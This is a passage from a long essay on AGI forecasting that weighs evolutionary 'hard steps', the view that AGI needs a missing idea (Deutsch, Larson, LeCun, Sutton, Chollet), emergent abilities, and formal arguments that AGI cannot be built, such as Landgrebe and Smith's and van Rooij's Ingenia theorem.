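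Telescopes may eventually help to decide between these accounts. Watson expects that astronomers may find planets with atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none with atmospheres like its later, oxygen-rich ones. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, explains in its account of Mills and colleagues' paper that astronomers should find the full range if there are no hard steps. We would learn something about photosynthesis from either result, but much less about brains.

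There is also a dispute about whether Earth's history is evidence about other planets. Charles Lineweaver reviewed Snyder-Beattie and colleagues in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference. According to a critical letter in Inference, he seems to accept that people were unlikely to evolve on Earth by now. But he sees no good reason to think that life elsewhere goes through the same transitions, so he does not infer that intelligence is rare in the universe. This matters less for the evolutionary argument than for the search for aliens, since engineers want to know how hard it was to produce the kind of mind that exists on Earth.

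### What luck would mean for engineers

Engineers can build a thinking machine without repeating three of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' four transitions, which are the origin of life, the complex cell and sex. Even if all three were astronomically unlikely, AGI would be no harder to build. Only luck that came with or after the first nervous systems could matter, and the existence of clever animals and the count of recent hard steps provide some evidence against such luck.

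If animals with neurons needed unusual luck to evolve human-level intelligence, rerunning evolution on computers would be a much less practical way to produce it. Cotra's evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, covers a single history of animals with neurons. If only one such history in a thousand leads to human-level intelligence, engineers should expect to run about a thousand of them, which takes 10⁴⁴ operations. If the figure is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no feasible amount of computing would be enough. Forecasts based on evolution have mostly ignored this problem. The anchor is an upper limit only if Earth's animals were not unusually lucky.

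If human intelligence turned out to be a fluke, the argument from problem difficulty would also be weaker, because it assumes that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. But that would not be an argument against AGI. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for people. Engineers had a working nuclear reactor in 1942, for example, though no animal ever evolved one. We would have to judge the prospects of AGI from what researchers can do, as we would need to even if human intelligence were not a fluke.

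Engineers also don't have to repeat any luck that evolution needed to produce intelligence, because they can study the brains of people, mice and flies. Similarly, in the string puzzle where every wrong guess scores zero, nobody can beat blind search, but somebody who is shown the string can copy it in a minute.

Copying a brain is far harder than copying a string. Biologists published the wiring diagram of a nematode's 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later researchers were still trying to build a simulation that behaved like the worm. Shulman and Bostrom note that models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well but might still miss something subtle and important. If evolution's lucky find was a feature of early neurons that nobody has noticed, engineers could study brains for a long time without realising they needed to copy it.

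The timing of the luck in evolution also affects what progress would look like. If it came early, in a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend, then engineers who had reproduced an animal's general abilities would have done most of the work. Shulman warns that there might then be little notice between a machine as clever as a mouse or a chimpanzee and one as clever as a person. If the luck came late, between apes and people, a research programme could match the apes and then stall. Engineers would at least know roughly where to look, because they can compare ape and human brains and genomes. If the missing ability was language, they also have everything that people have written down.

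## The view that AGI needs an unexplained leap

Many people who doubt that today's research will produce AGI accept that AGI is possible, but think it needs a conceptual discovery that current research has not made. This missing-idea view contradicts the trajectory claim but not the eventuality claim. The physicist David Deutsch, one of the view's best-known defenders, thinks AGI is bound to come. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's list of points he discussed in a talk at Cambridge describes AGI as "inevitable but very hard", with no sign that it is imminent.

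### What "leap" can mean

People who say that AGI needs a leap may mean that general intelligence differs in kind from anything current systems have, so extending those systems would never produce it. They may mean that AGI requires a discovery nobody has made yet. Or they may mean that something is missing, but nobody can say what.

A difference in kind doesn't always require a discovery. Ice differs in kind from water, but cooling water for long enough will produce it. If general intelligence were like ice, it could appear suddenly in a system that developers had just kept training. A discovery can also be necessary without creating a new kind of thing. The transformer does much the same job as earlier networks for text, but it lets thousands of chips work on a passage in parallel, and without something like it, probably nobody could have afforded to train GPT-3. A gap that nobody can specify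 might turn out to be a difference in kind, a missing discovery, or many ordinary engineering problems.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, disputes the assumption that intelligence lies on a single scale. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" spent on it, and cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive models to a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student. The essay objects that school grades follow a series of developmental changes in children, and that nobody has shown these changes to lie at measurable distances along one line. This is a fair objection to extending a line on a graph until it reaches "AGI", but it doesn't establish a difference in kind, because a system could still improve with training on several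 scales at once.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, thought that optimists kept committing what he called the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, reports Dreyfus's complaint that researchers pictured a single path leading to AI and counted even trivial improvements in a program as steps along it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

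Steady progress doesn't by itself show that a method will reach its goal. A monkey trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree could get a little higher every year until it reached the top. But this analogy is persuasive because everybody already knows why climbing a tree can't get you to the moon. Anyone who applies it to AI has to explain what would stop AI methods from reaching general intelligence. Dreyfus proposed that the obstacle was common sense.

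Bar-Hillel had made a more specific argument of this sort about machine translation, a field he had worked in. In 1960 he asked how a machine could translate a story in which a little boy finds his toy box "in the pen". Readers see at once that this is a playpen, because a box won't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact. The machine would also need a universal encyclopedia, an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical".

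Bar-Hillel was right about what the programs of his day lacked, and the programmers who kept adding dictionary entries and grammar rules never overcame the problem. Current language models handle the sentence easily, although nobody wrote them an encyclopedia. They learned the relative sizes of pens and boxes, and much else, by predicting text, so Bar-Hillel was wrong to conclude that nobody would fill the gap. The other versions of the missing-idea view could be wrong in the same way.

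Dreyfus judged AI's timelines well but underestimated what machines would eventually do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) made fun of Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human table-tennis players, including every match against a beginner. But the optimists did no better. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

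Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, counts the first-step fallacy as one of four. Another is the assumption that what people find easy is easy for machines. Moravec explained that it usually isn't, because evolution has spent a billion years on perception and movement, while deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought." A third fallacy, the "wishful mnemonic," concerns naming. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has begged the question, and should call it G0034 and see whether anyone is still convinced. Test names cause the same problem. When systems beat the human scores on reading-comprehension benchmarks, headlines announced that computers now read better than people, although many such tests let a machine find the right answers through statistical shortcuts.

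The last of the four is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence that human concepts depend heavily on the body and on emotion. This seems her weakest reason to doubt AGI, since it concerns how people think, and a machine might not need to think the same way to be generally intelligent.

Some of her examples dated quickly. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. But she left open whether more layers and more data would be enough or whether "something more fundamental is missing", and concluded that AI was still closer to alchemy than to a science. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had made the same comparison more hopefully in 1977, because the alchemists' experiments supplied the data for chemistry.

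### Deutsch and Larson on new hypotheses

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argues that physics guarantees AGI is possible, since a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks the field had nevertheless made "no progress whatever" in sixty years because it had the wrong philosophy.

Deutsch's argument starts from the ability he thinks sets people apart, creating new explanations. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing, looking for faults in their guesses and throwing out those that fail, rather than by deriving them from observations. He therefore thinks a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas rests on a false theory of knowledge, and he compares building one to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. In his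 view, programmers can't specify what an AGI program has to do until somebody understands how guessing and criticism create explanations. In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch again put conjecture at the centre and argued that an AGI must be free to make its own conjectures.

Deutsch also gives a reason for optimism. He argues that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the information responsible for this ability must lie in the few places where human and chimpanzee DNA differ. He thinks it plausible that "just a single idea" stands in the way of AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

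The DNA does limit how much information the human additions could contain. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which at two bits each comes to about 9 megabytes, and most of those differences have nothing to do with the brain. But a software update can be tiny because it modifies an enormous program that already exists. If the human additions work only on top of what an ape's brain already does, engineers also need the ape's part, which the 9 megabytes don't include. Deutsch would answer that the ape's part matters little because apes copy useful behaviour without understanding what it is for, while Moravec's remark about the veneer implies that it matters a lot.

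Erik Larson, a computer scientist, identifies nearly the same gap but calls it abduction, the logician's term for inference to a new hypothesis. Suppose a man comes home to a wet kitchen floor. If he knows that a pipe has burst, he can deduce that the floor will be wet. If he has found it wet on ten Tuesdays running, he can conclude by induction that it will be wet next Tuesday. If he guesses that the washing machine leaks on laundry day, he is using abduction. His observations don't include the washing machine, and countless other explanations would fit them. The Next Web (2021) quotes Larson as saying that we guess which hypotheses are plausible "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities". Researchers tried to program abduction in the 1980s and 1990s, but a person normally had to list the permitted hypotheses in advance, so the programs chose between hypotheses without inventing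 any.

A reviewer for the Independent Institute reduces Larson's book to three steps: human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and therefore computers don't have human-level intelligence. This argument is weak as a forecast because neural networks learned to translate well even though nobody knows how to write down the rules for good translation.

In *The End of Science?*, the last chapter of his book, Larson (2021) argues that current AI works by induction, that induction is "provably distinct" from abduction, and that there is therefore no way to get from one to the other. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the distinction is between forms of inference, while the question is what a trained network can do. Natural selection produced animals that form hypotheses, though it forms none itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example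 in 2023 of a detective novel that reaches the sentence in which the detective names the culprit. The only reliable way to predict the next word is to work out who did it, so training by prediction could reward abduction. Testing is needed to find out whether it produces abduction or only a large stock of familiar plots.

AlphaEvolve, described earlier, runs something like Popper's procedure, in which a language model makes guesses and a scoring program tests them. Deutsch and Larson can fairly reply that people wrote the scoring program. Darwin changed people's minds about what a theory of species had to explain, rather than meeting a standard that earlier naturalists had set. A search tool still falls short of a scientist, but the gap is narrower than Larson describes, because coming up with the guesses no longer requires a person.

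### What LeCun, Sutton, Sutskever and Chollet think is missing

Several prominent AI researchers also think that the current approach lacks something, and each names the ingredient.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing piece is a **world model**, a part of the system that predicts the physical consequences of actions. In July 2026 he explained why he had left Meta to build such models at his company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end. In Seoul that October, he said that no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car could drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). He concluded that language "turns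 out to be easy" but the real world does not. AMI Labs uses a design called a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

LeCun supports this with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, for a total of about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore seen at least as much data as the largest models have read, and LeCun infers that training on text alone will never reach the human level. The arithmetic is right, but the inference is doubtful, because children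 born blind receive none of this visual data and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. They do learn through touch, hearing and movement, which supports LeCun's point about interacting with the world but not his point about the quantity of data.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing ingredient is **learning from experience**. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal that would make one outcome better than another. It also stops learning when its developers release it. Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Enthusiasts for large models often cite his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that methods relying on computation eventually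 beat methods that build in human knowledge. He replied that training on human text is a way of building in human knowledge.

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks the models resemble the first. He added afterwards that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He has ideas about what it is but has declined to discuss them in public.

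François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, thinks the missing ability is **learning new skills efficiently**. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. On this definition, great skill is no evidence of intelligence if it came from unlimited practice. Each ARC puzzle therefore shows a few examples of a rule meant to be new to the solver and asks for the next case. Chollet wants to combine neural networks with a search through short programs.

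The four complaints overlap because they all concern how much a system needs to see before it can cope with something new. LeCun and Sutskever even use the same example of a teenager learning to drive. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from 2025, quantifies the difference between AI and people using DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II to reach the top league. Even a professional who had spent two-thirds of every day playing from birth to the age of 35 would have played for only 23 years, about 2,600 times less. The essay's claim that no language model has ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field is weaker, since AlphaEvolve had found its method for multiplying matrices six months earlier. A sceptic could credit the search program around the model, but the combined system would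 still have produced the idea.

These critics agree about the symptoms but not the cause. LeCun would change what a network predicts, Sutton would change where its data comes from, and Chollet would add a different kind of search. Chollet might be satisfied by a system that solved every new puzzle on a screen, but LeCun would also want it to handle physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Sutton thinks a machine as intelligent as a squirrel would be most of the way to human intelligence, while Deutsch thinks the largest gap is between apes and people. The possibility that something is missing should be taken seriously because several well-informed people independently believe it. But they can't all be right about what it is, so the case for any one ingredient is weaker than the case that something is missing.

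According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leap of human genius, and that a system should run embodied simulations to build physical intuition before it derives formulas or writes code. If he is right, the lack of a world model that LeCun describes would explain why Larson finds hypotheses missing.

Several people who think AGI requires a missing idea worry that the success of language models makes its discovery less likely. François Chollet said on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and that language models had drawn attention away from everything else. Larson makes a similar complaint, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who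 warned in the 1950s that expensive, centrally managed "megabuck" science would crowd out new ideas, because an idea looks like a bad investment until somebody has made it work. The worry is reasonable, but LeCun and Sutskever both left large AI companies to look for the missing idea, and both found investors.

### Does anyone have to understand the leap first?

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, which is a good reply to Deutsch's claim that the philosophy has to come first. It is a weaker reply to the claim that engineers need *some* new idea, because they can't search as extensively as evolution did.

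Deep learning is a closer precedent. Nobody designed GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from examples, or could explain beforehand why predicting text would produce it. Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, thinks that the 2020 paper reporting this ability "marks the AGI moment", because one model could suddenly do the work of many specialised ones, though it beat them on some tasks and lost on many others. If Sloan is right, the leap has already happened and most people missed it. Even if Sloan is wrong, engineers have built systems with important abilities without first having the idea that each ability supposedly required.

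Past surprises don't guarantee the next one, however. People remember the abilities that appeared unexpectedly and forget those that didn't appear when predicted. Mitchell recalls that newspapers and carmakers expected self-driving cars to be everywhere by 2020, largely because of the same deep learning that later produced GPT-3. Success at a task also need not show the general ability that the task was thought to require. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed that a machine could play chess without being able to do anything else.

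Believers answer that doubters keep moving the gap, from chess to Go to conversation, by deciding after each machine's success that the task never needed real intelligence. A gap that moves after every success explains very little. Still, people can have honest reasons to move it. Many people in 1960 sincerely believed that good chess required general intelligence, and they were right to change their minds after Deep Blue. Moving the gap becomes a problem when someone does it every time without becoming less confident that the gap exists.

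### Emergent abilities

If networks sometimes acquire abilities suddenly as they grow, they might reach AGI without anyone having a new idea, even if AGI differs in kind from current systems. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported many apparent jumps of this sort. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

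Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the examiner gives credit only if all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
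|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is right, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit seems to have learned almost nothing, and then between 80% and 99% it seems to learn arithmetic all at once. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers by how many symbols were wrong, and the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-processing networks appear to have emergent abilities by scoring them harshly enough.

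All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right measure. A bank can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so a model that improves gradually can seem to the customer to improve suddenly. But that sudden improvement is no reason to think that a different kind of change happened inside the network.

Later work has found some jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on several tests, models did no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and that this threshold remained with graded scores. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the inside of a tiny transformer as it learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, then quite abruptly got the new ones right. Its method amounts to adding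 numbers by rotating points around circles, and they found that it had developed this method gradually, starting long before its performance jumped. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several sizes, repeating the training at each size from different random starting points. Some runs learned a task and others didn't, and larger models were more likely to succeed. A person who trained only one model of each size would have seen a jump at the first size where that run happened to succeed.

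Some jumps in behaviour are real, but the ones researchers have explained had gradual causes. This mildly supports the trajectory claim, since a network can go from failing to succeeding without a new idea from its developers. But relying on emergence to supply whatever is missing is risky, because in all of these cases the network's structure allowed the ability and its training rewarded it. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release can't store a new skill in them, however large it is, so scale alone won't resolve Sutton's complaint. Someone has to change how the system is built or run, whether or not that counts as a new fundamental idea.

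### The burden of proof

Larson writes that "the onus is squarely on AI mythologists", his name for people who predict human-level AI, to explain how current work will get there. He is right about anyone who claims that current research is on a path to AGI. But someone who claims that current methods will fail is also making a prediction and needs to give a reason for it. Only someone who says "I don't know" has no prediction to justify, and that person can't be confident that AGI is far away.

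*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, partly because AI systems can't yet learn from video as they learn from text. But it says in a footnote about that problem that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone who has no idea when the problem will be solved can't be 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next seven years, unless the other obstacles justify that confidence on their own. The essay lists others, such as the cost of electricity and the shortage of training data for many jobs, but they mostly make it harder to reach AGI by scaling and don't make it less likely that someone will have a good idea.

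People who believe AGI has arrived can be just as vague. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

The view that AGI needs a missing idea can be tested if its proponents say in advance which ability is missing, which systems will continue to lack it, and what performance would prove them wrong. Chollet has come closest to doing this. He published his puzzles before machines could solve them, and in December 2024 he added the stopping rule that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. His latest puzzles are interactive games without instructions. AGI Society notes that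 Astra scored 62.7% on them under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. Under the stopping rule, the question now is whether Chollet can devise another set.

LeCun's examples would make a good test if he specified the kind of system as well as the task. He would be wrong if a robot controlled by a language model learned household chores as quickly as a ten-year-old, and right if only robots with his kind of world model could do it. A robot that used both would not settle the question, because both sides could cite it as support. Sutton's version of the test needs a system that gets steadily better at a job by doing it for months, without examples from people.

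Deutsch's view is the hardest to test, because almost any explanation a model offers might come from something it has read. One way around this would be to train a model only on text written before 1905 and see whether it could arrive at special relativity. If it did, Deutsch and Larson would find the result very hard to explain away. Failure would tell us less, since far less text survives from before 1905 than today's models train on, and almost no one who read that text at the time arrived at special relativity either.

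## Arguments that AGI cannot be built

Most people who think AGI needs a missing idea expect somebody to find that idea eventually. A smaller group of critics hold the impossibility view, that nobody can build AGI on a computer or that no feasible procedure leads to it. If they are right, the eventuality claim is false, at least for computers.

### Why physics seems to permit it

The usual argument that AGI is possible starts from two premises: a brain is a physical object, and a computer can simulate any finite physical object. A simulated brain with a microphone and a loudspeaker could therefore hold a conversation as well as a living one, so at least one program with human-level intelligence must exist.

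The second step is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which grew out of a narrower thesis. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that whatever a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure, given unlimited paper and time, a very simple idealised computer (a Turing machine) can calculate too. Their thesis is about calculation and does not cover physical systems such as weather, planets or brains. In 1985 David Deutsch, who thinks AGI is possible but needs an idea nobody has had, extended it to physics by proposing that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could.

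*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) points out that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Mathematics alone can't prove it, because it depends on what nature contains. An experimenter could refute it by finding a physical process whose behaviour no program can calculate. Nobody has found one, and the laws physicists use seem to be computable to any desired precision. But physicists still have no complete theory that covers both gravity and quantum mechanics, so such a process could still turn up.

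The principle also sets no limit on the computing resources a simulation might need. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10²⁶. If each particle had only two possible states, an ordinary computer would need up to 2 to the power of 10²⁶ numbers to describe them exactly. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth, but it would still need at least one quantum bit for every particle. Nobody plans to simulate a brain this way. People who take brain simulation seriously expect a model of the neurons and their connections to be enough, but this is an assumption about brains that doesn't follow from the principle.

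The principle therefore supports the claim that AGI is possible but does not help researchers find the program. According to the more interesting impossibility arguments, some program would behave like a person, but nobody could find it.

Natural selection produced human brains, and children become competent adults by learning from an ordinary, messy world. An argument that AGI cannot be built is mistaken if the same reasoning would also prove that evolution could not have produced those brains or that children could not learn, even if nobody can find the error. A critic therefore has to identify something that evolution and children have and engineers lack.

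### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. A second edition followed in 2025. They are strict materialists, so they do not think that the mind does anything beyond physics. Their argument, as Landgrebe and Smith restate it in the 2026 paper, runs roughly as follows:

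1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that such a system generates.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no stable set of possible states that a scientist could specify beforehand. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, and engineers can write equations for it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could calculate what a complex system does next if somebody had the right equations and starting conditions. They claim that nobody will ever obtain them, so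 faster computers would not help.

They describe the difficulty in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One die thrown a million times and a million dice thrown once each both average about 3.5, so dice throws are ergodic.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses has her wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, which is a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If many players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, the expected wealth per player is about $13,150, because a few players make enormous fortunes. The typical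 player has 52 cents, and about 86% of players have lost money.

Someone who judged this gamble by the average would badly misjudge her own prospects. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. Training makes a network's average error small on a sample of past cases. Statistical learning theory gives some assurance that the error will stay small on new cases, provided they come from the same source as the old ones and everything occurs at the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the new cases never come from quite the same source and the assurance never applies.

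The premise is reasonable, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. A driver who learned in Leeds has no guarantee that she can drive in Naples, but she probably can. Non-ergodicity doesn't prevent modelling either, since the gamble is non-ergodic and a few lines of arithmetic model it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. The whole argument then depends on the third premise, that nobody can get an adequate model of such a system, and the gamble doesn't support that premise.

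How plausible the third premise is depends on what the model has to do. Nobody will write equations that predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but AGI does not require them. A simulated brain with slightly wrong starting conditions would soon think different thoughts from the original, much as identical twins think differently from each other, but it could be just as clever. Landgrebe and Smith object that intelligence needs the entire system to function, because even a partial disturbance such as intoxication impairs it. Some disturbances do impair it, but brains can also tolerate very large ones. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to talk and attend school.

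Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, but only reproduce a single path through it. This is true, but a living brain can't predict an open environment either. If an exact simulation of a lawyer practised law as well as the lawyer, it would be as intelligent as she is, even though neither could predict what the next client would say.

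Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against relying on a theorem that believers in neural networks often cite. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved in 1989 that a sufficiently large network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this proves only that suitable settings exist, not that training will find them, and that it assumes a fixed function. The theorem has the same limitation as Deutsch's principle.

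One objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that it would also rule out evolution. Natural selection could only keep genes that had done well in earlier environments, and a child can learn only from past experience. If learning from a changing world could never produce a mind that copes with novelty, neither process should have succeeded. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains do not work by mathematical modelling. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. But evolution produced the brain without needing a model of it.

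That answer exempts evolution from the argument, but it also helps engineers, because nobody who trains a neural network writes down a model of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the trained network is itself a huge implicit model, and that this kind will fail too. But they have already accepted that a computer could follow the brain's dynamics if somebody knew them. A computer could therefore cope with novelty the way the brain does, and their remaining claim is that no search by people will find that way. They may be right, but non-ergodicity doesn't show it, because evolution found it in a non-ergodic world.

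They also argue that much of human skill is unconscious, so nobody could supply training data for it. This is a serious difficulty for a system that learns only from what people have written. A robot that practises a skill produces its own data, as an apprentice does, though this doesn't show that robots can learn efficiently enough that way.

Much of the 2026 paper is about flaws in the tests that developers use to show progress. Landgrebe and Smith concede that these flaws do not establish their thesis. A faulty test can't show whether a machine has an ability, let alone that the ability is impossible. They also predict that machines will fail on tests that keep supplying material absent from their training, which is much easier to check than a claim about every machine anyone will ever build. But they acknowledge in the same paper that models show measurable, if more modest, performance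 on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data, which is some reason to doubt the prediction.

### A proof about learning from people

A second argument, which comes with a formal proof, is that machine learning cannot find a program with human-like behaviour in a realistic amount of time. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors make this argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, and therefore that such a program exists in principle.

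They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect examples, free of errors and bias, of what people do in different situations. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of *n* ones and zeros, with a behaviour. She may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a roughly human way.

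The standard for "roughly human" is extremely low. Write *B* for the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ for those that a person might show in situation *s*. A program that picks at random gets a human-like behaviour with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program *A* has to satisfy

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, the margin is 1/*n*, and situations are 1,000 bits long, she needs 25.1% instead of 25%. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, so long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

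Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof connects it to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that theorists already believe to be hard. The input is a sample of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is hard.

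Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could apply it to Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run the method many times and test each resulting program on fresh samples. At least one run would very probably yield a program that beat chance if the perfect program existed, and none would if it didn't. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Theorists believe that no method can do this, so they should conclude that hers does not exist.

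Hardness results of this kind rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. Guerzhoy (2026) names two in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, as it can check a completed sudoku of any size. The first assumption is that computers cannot solve all such problems quickly, and the second is that they still could not if they were allowed to make random choices. Most specialists accept the first. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P ≠ NP.

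Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a tractable procedure that *provably* finds it. That standard is too high. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without a procedure that provably led to one. Even without a proof, people can have good evidence that a search will succeed, although such evidence would justify calling success "very likely", not "inevitable".

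### What the theorem is about

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identified a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. Ingenia's data record human behaviour in the description of the problem, but the proof requires her method to work on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which needn't resemble anything a person does. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on those samples, and then the contradiction would not follow.

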